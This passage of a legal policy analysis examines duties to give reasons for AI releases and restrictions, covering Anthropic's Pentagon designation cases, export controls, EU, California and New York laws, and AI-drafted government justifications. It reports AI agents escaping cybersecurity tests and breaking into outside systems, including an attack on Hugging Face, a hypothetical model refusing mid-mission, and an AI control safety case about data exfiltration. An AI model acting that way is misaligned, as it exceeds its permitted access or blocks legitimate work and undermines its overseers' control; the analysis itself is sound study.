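A challenger therefore has to find signs of pretext in the government's own file before a judge will look at an email like this one. Judge Berzon had criticised the same obstacle in the Oregon logging case. Constitutional claims are an exception, since courts can usually consider outside evidence on them. The technical exception may matter even more for AI, because an agency that misunderstands how a model works will probably not include in its file the evidence that would correct its mistake.

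### The second designation

The department made its other designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. Notice & Comment describes the statute as rarely used. The agency must normally notify the company and let it respond, but can act first if there is an urgent national security interest. In its court brief, Anthropic (2026) said it received notice on March 4 but did not see the determination until March 19.

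Challenges under this law go straight to the D.C. Circuit. On April 8 the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of courts managing military procurement during an active conflict.

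At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson instead accused Hegseth of overreach.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude in its systems as a national security risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal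 appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). It left the Secretary to weigh the risks of a new technology. It also rejected the free speech claim because the designation stemmed from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms rather than its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

This case for the designation is stronger than Michael's original one because it does not depend on Anthropic having remote access. Suppose a commander plans a rescue with Claude's help, and the model refuses halfway through because the task resembles something its developer trained it to avoid. The mission may then fail even though nobody sabotaged it. Testers cannot try every situation in advance, and a supplier that openly objects to some military uses may be more likely to build a model that refuses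 them.

Henderson wrote in dissent that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply chain risk under the law, ABC News reports. On her reading, the commander's problem would remain, but the department would have to solve it through ordinary procurement, by testing the model, negotiating different terms or choosing another supplier.

### Why the courts disagreed

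The two courts were applying different statutes to much the same events.

| Question | Judge Lin, under § 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, under § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Can a dispute over contract terms support a finding of risk? | No, because open refusal is not sabotage | Yes, together with Claude's built-in restrictions |
| Does it matter that AI models are opaque? | Not by itself, since all of them are | Yes, it makes a supplier's reliability harder to judge |
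| Why did the department act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused its terms |
| Result | Designation cancelled | Designation upheld |

Section 4713 refers to "any person" rather than an "adversary", which helped the government in the D.C. Circuit because the government did not have to show that Anthropic was an enemy. But the section defines the risk in terms of sabotage, malicious functions and other manipulation. Henderson's reading fits those words better, though the majority's reading deals more directly with the danger of unreliable software.

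The standard of review explains less of the disagreement. The 2018 law requires the D.C. Circuit to set aside a designation that is arbitrary and capricious or lacks substantial support in the record. As written, that test is at least as demanding as the one Lin applied. The judges differed over what counts as support. Lin wanted a specific reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its models, and said that even the greatest deference could not make up for the lack of one. The majority let the department predict future trouble from the dispute and the nature of the technology. The Supreme Court had deferred to a similar prediction about nuclear waste in *Baltimore Gas*, but in that case the agency had openly discussed the uncertainty.

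The courts applied different statutes, but that cannot explain why they disagreed about motive. Lin's account of the motive fits Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic, which the government conceded it had no legal authority to impose. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower decision about the department's own supply chain, which is easier to explain on security grounds.

The courts also treated the lack of warning differently. In August, the D.C. Circuit held in a case brought by the Chinese sensor maker Hesai that the government must normally give a company notice, its unclassified evidence and a chance to reply before labelling it a security risk. Lin relied on that ruling. In the September case, Hegseth had invoked an urgent national security interest in one sentence, and the majority treated any error as harmless, according to Anthropic's account in Bot Mutiny's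 *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The error hardly seems harmless, since the memorandum's main claim was wrong and Anthropic could have corrected it within a day. Hegseth might have gone ahead anyway, but he would have needed a different reason from the start.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a supply chain risk. The government could reply that the law covers only procurement, and that a company can avoid the problem by accepting the department's terms. But a supplier that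 warned the military about a real defect might then hesitate to insist on a restriction.

The rehearing request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's judgment was still in effect on the day of the September ruling, so the government-wide ban remained blocked, but the department could exclude Claude from its own supply chain.

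### The export-control order

On June 12, while both cases were in progress, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The department did not state its reasons in its letter. It lifted the restriction on June 30, and the models returned the next day. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) discusses the episode alongside the government's nominally voluntary framework for testing models before release.

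Here the APA would have helped Anthropic very little. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides, in 50 U.S.C. § 4821, that most functions under it are exempt from the APA's main procedural and review sections. The exemption removes:

- the notice-and-comment procedure for rules;
- the duty to state brief grounds when denying a request;
- court review for arbitrary and capricious decisions.

A developer therefore cannot ask a court to apply *State Farm* or the APA ruling in the census case to an export-control letter. Because § 4821 excludes only the APA, the developer can still argue that the government violated the Constitution or that officials clearly exceeded their legal powers. The second argument rarely succeeds. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit rejected a Chinese textile company's claim that the Commerce Department could not restrict exports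 to it over alleged forced labour, because the company had not shown a clear enough violation of the statute.

A due process claim modelled on Hesai's would probably be more promising. The developer would have to show that the order took away a legally protected interest, and the government could answer that it had no time to give notice. That answer might be convincing if the model could help attackers immediately, but it would be much weaker if officials had known about the dangerous capability for months.

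The government has serious reasons for wanting this freedom. A detailed public explanation might reveal to hostile states what a model can do or which safeguards to attack. A month of comments and hearings might also take too long, particularly if the developer was about to publish the model's weights. These concerns support acting quickly and keeping some evidence secret, but they do not explain why the developer should receive no reasons at all.

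The March memorandum shows why the lack of stated reasons matters. Its central claim was false, and the government abandoned that claim only after having to defend it in court. An official who never has to write down a reason can make the same mistake without anyone noticing. A developer also needs to know what the government objects to before it can fix the problem. If the concern was help with cyberattacks, for example, the developer might be able to block the relevant functions and keep the rest of the model available.

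Even without the exemption, a court might not have acted in time. Lin suspended the March designation 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a federal court, and the June restriction lasted only 18 days. The agency itself would therefore have to provide most of the protection, by issuing a short written statement with the order and promptly giving the developer a chance to reply.

The 2018 supply chain law offers a partial model, because it lets the government submit classified evidence to the court. An export-control law could require the government to give the developer a confidential explanation, a judge a fuller classified version, and the public a summary. Our biosecurity researcher would need that summary both when the government imposed a restriction and when it lifted one. Without it, she could not tell whether the government had lifted a restriction because the developer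 had fixed a dangerous capability, because officials had found their fears were mistaken, or because the two sides had simply reached a deal.

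## What AI laws already require developers to write, and who can challenge it

When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it gave no reasons. Newer laws in the EU, California and New York address the opposite situation, in which a developer releases a model and outsiders want to know why it thought the release was safe. These laws require the largest developers to write about their models' risks, but none requires a developer to answer an objection from an outside biosecurity researcher.

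### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model falls into this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The article does not expressly require the developer to explain why it considered release acceptable.

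A Code of Practice that independent experts drafted in 2025 fills this gap. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers must find another way to show this. Signatories to its safety and security chapter must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report includes:

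- a detailed justification of why the systemic risks are acceptable, with the safety margins the developer used;
- the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- an account of how the developer decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders influenced the decision;
- the results of its risk assessments and any reports from independent evaluators.

This is very close to a deployment justification. The developer must normally bring in outside evaluators, unless it cannot find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The developer must also update the report if it has reason to think the justification has been seriously undermined.

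The developer should send the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the EU market, although a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and complete it within 15 business days. The developer does not have to wait for approval, so the AI Office may find a flaw in the argument only after millions of people have started using the model.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, fine the developer, and order it to add safeguards or withdraw the model. The Commission must give reasons for such an order, and the developer can challenge the order in the EU courts, which apply the manifest-error test to complex scientific assessments.

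Outsiders have far fewer rights. The code requires developers to publish only a summary of the Model Report, which can leave out sensitive commercial information, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Under the Act, companies that build their own AI systems on a model ("downstream providers") have a formal right to complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. The researcher could try to persuade the Act's scientific panel to send the Commission an alert, but if the Commission did nothing, she would probably have no decision to contest.

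### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time. In summer 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models had escaped from cybersecurity tests and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). The Commission asked both companies for more information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing their replies on December 6 and that formal investigations could begin that month. The companies could face fines of up to 3 percent of annual sales.

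*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. The Commission's argument is stronger for models on sale in the EU than for experimental ones that the companies never released there.

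The incidents also show that a deployment justification written for launch can come too late, because the models did the damage during testing.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), these developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must arise in one of several listed ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

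The developer therefore has to disclose what it found, but not why it thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. The law also sets no minimum standard for the framework. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks.

SB 53 comes closer to requiring reasons when a developer makes a material change to its framework, because the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that replaced six weeks of outside testing with two weeks of internal testing would have to explain the change, much as an agency would under *Fox*. But the law does not specify what the justification must cover, so the developer could leave out the findings that led it to promise outside testing.

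The transparency report must give people a way to contact the developer, but the developer does not have to reply. Employees who work on these risks can report a danger anonymously inside the company, which must update them every month on its investigation. They can also sue if the company retaliates against them.

SB 53 allows developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. But the law does not require them to keep a full record of a deployment decision, including every test run and internal objection.

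Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue over a missing report, a misleading statement or a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and the law does not provide for a court to stop a release.

### Two tests of the California approach

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's new law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and its framework required extra safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages research. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

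OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. It concluded that the model lacked this ability based on indirect tests and its own experts, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure the ability.

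Because the framework was written down, critics could point to the exact commitment they thought OpenAI had broken. But nobody had to decide who was right. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and the Midas Project could not take the dispute to court under SB 53. OpenAI's position was also awkward because it had written the ambiguous sentence itself. Outsiders cannot rely on a developer's commitments before a launch if the developer can decide on launch day what they mean.

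The California Attorney General used other laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, when he sued OpenAI on November 16 over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* seeks a court order changing the company's practices. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI responded that every major AI lab faces this problem and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

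According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents in testing more than 80 times but publicly disclosed only 27 cases. SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report many of the others. Under its reporting rules, a loss of control is a critical incident only if it causes death or injury or meets another test, such as deception by the model that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent's break-in to a company's servers may not qualify if it hurts no one.

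### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on March 27, 2026, signed a replacement that takes effect on January 1, 2027. She had objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The replacement copied most of California's law and dropped this ban, which was the standard a court could have used to judge a developer's reasons for release.

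The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), is still stricter than SB 53 in some ways. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days, and penalties rise to $3 million after the first violation. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops or releases a frontier model in the state. The statement mainly covers who owns the company and whom to contact, though it may look like a licence application.

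As in California, only the Attorney General can sue over these violations, and the act expressly creates no private right of action. But the act also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services add reporting and publication requirements, and the office could use this power to demand a full deployment justification. New York's administrative law would then require the office to explain its new rule, and developers could challenge that explanation in court.

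### The federal voluntary framework

At the federal level, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis describes the framework and the export-control letters together as licensing in practice. It also notes that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

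A formal refusal under a licensing statute would normally come with reasons and a right to go to court. But if a developer limits a release because officials asked it to, it may have no decision to challenge, even though the request was hard to refuse. The public cannot easily check the arrangement either. In November 2026 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Without that information, researchers cannot tell what officials test for or whether they have ever objected to a launch.

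### Proposals for stronger duties

Buhl and colleagues suggested in 2024 that regulators could use safety cases to check whether developers meet safety requirements. The same regulator could review a developer's case and decide whether the model could go ahead. They like the method's flexibility, because a developer can choose the evidence that suits its model. But they warn that regulators need enough skilled staff to review the cases, and that nobody yet knows how to show reliably that much more dangerous systems are safe.

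A later paper, *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025), tries to write out such an argument for a company that uses an AI agent internally and wants to show that the agent could not smuggle out data even if it tried. A team of testers makes the agent attack the company's safeguards. The argument depends on three claims: the testers got the agent to try as hard as it could, the safeguards work at least as well in real use, and the company was cautious in predicting real-world risk from the tests. A critic can dispute any of these claims. The agent is hypothetical, so the paper shows what a good argument might look like but does not show that a company could prove it for a real agent.

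Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. Capture means that an industry controls the regulator meant to supervise it. The worry is reasonable, since a company as large as Anthropic could afford to comply with rules that would ruin a smaller rival, and evaluators who work inside a lab might come to share its views. Requiring the regulator to give reasons would reduce this danger, because it would have to explain any decision to block a newcomer's model after approving a similar one from Anthropic.

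The table compares the laws and proposals. The last two rows assume that Congress passes a licensing law without the APA exemption it gave export controls.

| Law or proposal | Developer's written reasons | Regulator's reasons | Must anyone answer outsiders? | Record | Who can act or contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Why the risk is acceptable, sent to the AI Office | For any order against a developer | No | Model Report and supporting documents | The Commission can fine or restrict; the developer can sue |
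| SB 53 | Risk summaries; a justification for changing the framework | None, as no regulator approves releases | No | Redacted information, for five years | The Attorney General; employees over retaliation |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | For new rules | No | Redacted information, for five years | The Attorney General; developers can challenge new rules |
| Federal voluntary framework | None in public | None in public | No | Not public | Probably nobody |
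| Safety-case licensing | A full argument for safety | For refusing a licence | Only if the law says so | The safety case and its evidence | A refused developer; others only with standing |
| Amodei's outline | A risk assessment | For blocking training | Only if the law says so | The assessment and outside test results | A blocked developer; others only with standing |

### The First Amendment and compelled explanations

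The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship, but US courts are relatively lenient toward laws that require commercial disclosures. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer's advertisement to mention costs that clients might have to pay. A state can usually require such "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the duty is reasonably related to the state's purpose and not too burdensome. If a law makes a company express an opinion, courts may apply strict scrutiny. Few laws pass this test, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

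In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California requirement that online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children and plan how to reduce the risk. The state could see these reports only on request and had to keep them confidential. The court still held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it made companies give opinions on a controversial subject and decide which content was unsuitable for children.

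The Fifth Circuit was more lenient about the SEC's rule on share purchases, because it treated a company's reasons for buying its own shares as factual information under *Zauderer*. The two rulings suggest that the wording of an AI law could matter a great deal:

- "The model helped volunteers complete 14 of 20 laboratory steps" is a fact.
- "We released it because our safety committee judged this result too low to be dangerous" is a fact about the company's reasons.
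- "The remaining risk to society is acceptable" is much closer to an opinion.

The justification in the EU's code includes a statement of the third kind, so a US law requiring the same justification would be easier to challenge than SB 53. A state could reply that preventing biological attacks is a compelling interest, and that test results are less controversial than views on what children should see. That is a good argument, but no appeals court has ruled on it.

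xAI's pending appeal over California's training-data law, AB 2013, may give the first indication. Besides its trade-secret claim, the company argues that the law illegally compels speech and favours some ideas by letting developers keep data for security and military models secret, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* warns that a win for the company could undermine many kinds of transparency law across the country. Congress could also override state laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way where federal law preempts it.

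Developers could challenge a licensing law on different grounds, by arguing that a model, or at least its published weights, is a form of speech. Drug companies also have to argue that their products are safe before they can sell them, but courts treat that requirement as regulation of a product. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel accepted a similar speech argument about encryption software and struck down the export licensing rules. The court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the rehearing never took place. Courts have not settled whether model weights are speech.

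If they are, a licensing law would probably need the safeguards that the Supreme Court set for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide within a short, fixed time, any ban before a court ruling had to be brief, and the censor had to go to court and prove that the film was unprotected. Later cases added that a licensing law needs clear criteria to limit officials' discretion. Deadlines, clear criteria and fast access to a judge would be sensible for AI licensing even if the Constitution did not require them. The burden of proof is harder to reconcile with a safety case, which puts it on the developer, because *Freedman* would require the government to prove its case for blocking the model.

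## What the cases share, and how far they apply to AI companies

A future law could require AI developers to justify their releases, or require a regulator to justify allowing or blocking them. The older disputes are the best available evidence of how such duties work. The table compares ten of them. Most are famous because the decision-maker lost, so they do not show how often challenges succeed.

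| Dispute | Who had to give reasons | Who challenged | What the reviewer could see | What decided the case | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car airbags (1983) | NHTSA, for dropping a rule | Insurers | The rulemaking record | No explanation for rejecting an airbags-only rule | A new rule in 1984; Congress made airbags compulsory in 1991 |
| Benzene (1980) | OSHA | Industry | The rulemaking record | No finding of significant risk | OSHA set the same limit in 1987 |
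| Asbestos (1991) | EPA | Industry | A 45,000-page record | No proper comparison with milder measures | No new ban until 2024 |
| Census question (2019) | Secretary of Commerce | States, cities and campaign groups | The record, 12,000 added pages and testimony | A contrived reason | The government dropped the question |
| Greenhouse gases (2007) | EPA, for refusing a petition | States, cities and campaign groups | The refusal and its record | Reasons unrelated to the statute | A danger finding in 2009, which the EPA withdrew in 2026 |
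| Utah railway (2025) | Surface Transportation Board | A county and environmental groups | The impact statement and record | No defect; the Court deferred | The challengers lost their earlier victory |
| Virginiamycin (2002) | Council of the EU | Pfizer | The scientific advice and the Council's reply | No defect; the reply was good enough | The ban stayed |
| Benpat (2017) | ECHA | Two companies | The technical file and a hearing | No showing that a test would work | The board cancelled the test |
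| Glyphosate studies (2019) | EFSA, for refusing access | Four politicians | EFSA's reasons for secrecy | Commercial secrecy did not outweigh disclosure | EFSA now publishes studies early |
| Anthropic (2026) | Department of War | Anthropic | A four-page memo, declarations and an email | In one court, no evidence of sabotage and an apparent pretext | One designation cancelled, the other upheld |

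In most of the disputes the decision-maker lost, it had skipped a step, and the reviewer did not have to settle a scientific question. The Environmental Law Institute's *EPA On Appeal* describes the same pattern in a broader review of cases. The EPA usually won arguments about how it had weighed the evidence, but it was vulnerable when it did not explain a link in its reasoning or analyse a relevant factor. Similarly, a judge who could not assess a test of a model's weapons-related knowledge might still notice that the developer had tested a different version from the one it released.

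A skipped step can be easy to repair, and agencies sometimes reached the same decision after explaining it more fully. The SEC reached its original result again after *Chenery*, OSHA returned to a 1 ppm limit for benzene, and the EPA reissued its power-plant finding within a year of *Michigan v. EPA*.

Companies, including the insurers, brought six of the ten challenges. The challengers who wanted more protection or more openness usually had something specific to rely on. Massachusetts was losing coastline, and the four politicians had a legal right of access to documents. The biosecurity researcher who objects to an AI model's release has no such loss or right.

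### What agencies do after they lose

In *To the Chevron Station*, Schuck and Elliott (1990) studied appeals against federal agencies from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s and followed what agencies did after remands, to see whether court rulings control agencies' later decisions. Review mattered, but challengers eventually obtained a major change in the agency's position in only about 40 percent of the remanded cases.

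Wagner, in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* (2012), found that judicial review had less effect on the EPA's emission rules for toxic air pollutants. She examined all 90 rules, of which courts reviewed only about seven (8 percent). Public interest groups won almost every case they brought, yet the EPA did not reissue most of the rules that courts vacated. For the majority of the 90 rules, officials worked out the details with industry and heard from no one else. Wagner suggests that the threat of an expensive lawsuit gives industry extra influence, because officials pay more attention to commenters who can afford to sue. Her sample of litigated rules is small, but the warning applies to AI, where developers will usually have more money and information than their critics.

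Other scholars worry that strict review stops agencies from making rules at all, which lawyers call ossification. In *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable*, Shapiro and Murphy blame arbitrariness review for most of the burdens that courts have placed on rulemaking. The best-known evidence comes from a 1990 history of NHTSA, in which Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst found that courts often rejected the agency's safety standards but readily upheld its recalls of defective cars, and that the agency shifted from standards to recalls. A recall is easier to defend because the agency can point to a defect in a particular car, but by then people are already driving it. An AI regulator under similar pressure might stop setting standards for release and concentrate on punishing developers after an incident.

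Jason and Susan Yackee tested the ossification theory with statistics. In 2010 they analysed federal rulemaking from 1983 to 2006 and found little sign that procedural requirements generally slowed agencies down. In 2012 they reached a similar conclusion about the Interior Department's rules from 1950 to 1990. These results do not necessarily contradict Mashaw and Harfst, who studied costly safety rules that carmakers had good reason to fight. Averages also include many routine rules and omit any that officials were too discouraged to propose.

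Major rules can be slow to make. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of a recent change to the US air-quality standard for fine particles. The government took three years to change one number, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation.

### Judges' politics

Miles and Sunstein tested whether judges' politics affect which explanations they accept in *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (2008). Bolinder relies on their findings when he argues for lenient review. Sunstein and Miles describe the method in *Depoliticizing Administrative Law* (2009). They collected 653 appeals court cases from 1996 to 2006 about the factual and policy judgments of the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board. They normally classed an agency's decision as liberal if a company challenged it and as conservative if a union or public interest group did.

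| Judges appointed by | Votes to uphold liberal decisions | Votes to uphold conservative decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic presidents | 72% | 55% |
| Republican presidents | 58% | 72% |

The gap was much wider when all three judges on a panel came from the same party. All-Democratic panels favoured liberal decisions by 43 percentage points, and all-Republican panels favoured conservative ones by 29. The differences were small on mixed panels, perhaps because a judge who disagreed could point out when colleagues were departing from the law.

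Sunstein and Miles concede that one kind of decision may have been weaker on its merits, but that would not explain why the two groups of judges leaned in opposite directions.

The scholars disagree about the remedy. Miles and Sunstein thought there might be a case for softening hard-look review. Strauss replied in the same journal that *State Farm* and related cases set up a more reasonable relationship between courts and agencies than the two had suggested. In *Arbitrariness Review and Climate Change* (2022), Sunstein later stressed the doctrine's benefits, arguing that it makes politics less likely to override scientific and economic judgments.

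Changing the official standard of review may not make much difference. *Deference Realities* (Stiglitz, 2026) used specially trained language models to analyse appeals and found no consistent link between how much deference the law required and how often agencies won. Win rates can hide an effect, though, because agencies may write bolder rules when they expect lenient judges. In the Supreme Court, agencies win 92 percent of arbitrariness challenges according to *Thin Rationality Review* (Gersen and Vermeule, 2016), slightly more than Bolinder's figure implies.

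Legislators who write an AI law should therefore think as carefully about who will review decisions as about the legal test. Requiring mixed panels would probably reduce political voting more than adding another qualifier to the standard of review.

### How companies differ from agencies

*Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, points out that US agencies work under far more legal constraints than private technology companies. One of those constraints is the purpose of the statute an agency acts under, and in 2007 the Supreme Court judged the EPA's reasons against it. A developer that releases a model to keep up with a competitor doesn't have to meet such a test unless a law sets one.

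A company may lawfully seek profit, so finding a profit motive would not prove that its safety argument was a pretext. It is more useful to ask whether the argument could have stopped the release. The argument probably mattered if the company set its limit before seeing the test results, but probably did not if the company raised the limit after the model exceeded it and gave no technical reason.

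Companies can also claim free-speech rights against a duty to explain themselves, which an agency cannot do.

Speed is another difference. The two appeals to the EU chemicals board took 20 and 24 months. A developer that released a new model every four months would release five or six in that time. Caputo proposes that a government agency should have to go through a new procedure only when it materially changes an AI system it uses. Developers could follow a similar rule, keeping the existing justification for a minor update but writing a new one after a large rise in dangerous-capability scores.

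The remedy can also fail completely. Vacatur works on a rule because people no longer have to obey it. But if a developer has published a model's weights, cancelling the decision to release them does not remove the copies on other people's computers, so the review has to finish before the release.

### When AI writes the reasons

Agencies and companies can both ask an AI model to write their justifications. A US court dealt with an extreme example in May 2026, in a case about more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants worth over $100 million. The government had cancelled the grants in April 2025 at the direction of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team.

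In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026) describes how two DOGE employees chose the grants. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short project descriptions from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He did not define the term and limited each answer to 120 characters. Neither employee read the grant applications. ChatGPT's answer was yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes and a project to recover ancient Jewish texts.

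Fox put these answers in a column headed "DEI Rationale". The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written them, and later agreed that some made no sense. He asked DOGE to spare certain grants, but the two employees refused. DOGE then sent termination letters under his name that gave general grounds, such as that a grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities. The recipients could not tell from the letters who had made the decision or how.

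Judge McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The government argued that ChatGPT's answers had only provided context. According to *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026), the court replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, so the classifications were the government's own. The challengers had also argued that the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious, but McMahon did not list this among her grounds. The case therefore gives little guidance on how courts would treat a careful explanation that officials wrote with AI and then checked.

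The challengers won partly because Fox's blunt prompt had not been deleted. A more cautious official could have asked for neutral-sounding reasons and deleted the conversation. If a law requires a record of a deployment decision, that record should include the prompts, the drafts and the model version used.

Even honest users may learn less from writing reasons than they once did. The argument that people think harder when they have to explain themselves assumes that they write the explanation themselves. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale 2025) discusses a Nevada plan to have AI draft recommendations on unemployment benefits for a human referee to review, cutting the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* (Ascher and Lewis) describes a DOGE proposal that allowed 12 minutes of human review for each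 AI-generated plan to remove regulations. A developer could likewise use AI to generate ten safety arguments in an afternoon and publish the most persuasive one.

The written reason may also differ from the one that produced the decision. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* notes that nobody can be sure a model's explanation of its answer describes how it reached that answer. This resembles pretext, although there may be no intent to mislead. A court can question an official under oath and compare the testimony with old emails, but questioning a model may only produce another plausible explanation.

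Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency should have to explain how it chose and prompted a model, how it checked the results, and why it considers them reliable. US courts already require something similar for mathematical models. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, and that judges defer more to agencies that have audited their systems properly.

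Such a file has limits. *Machine Rulemaking* imagines that the US Food and Drug Administration uses a model that predicts pills with a certain chemical structure and certain ingredients are likely to harm children, but nobody knows why. The agency could probably satisfy a court by publishing information about the model's design, training and tests, but a drug company would still not know which feature of its pill to change. The note therefore recommends more public scrutiny after a rule takes effect, when people can compare the predictions with what happens. Such scrutiny would suit a prediction about side effects better than a decision to publish dangerous model weights.

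In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, which Pasquale discusses, judges held that a minister had to consider the public's submissions himself and could not rely only on a summary. A deployment law could add a similar safeguard by requiring a named executive to read the main objections, sign the answers and take questions about them.

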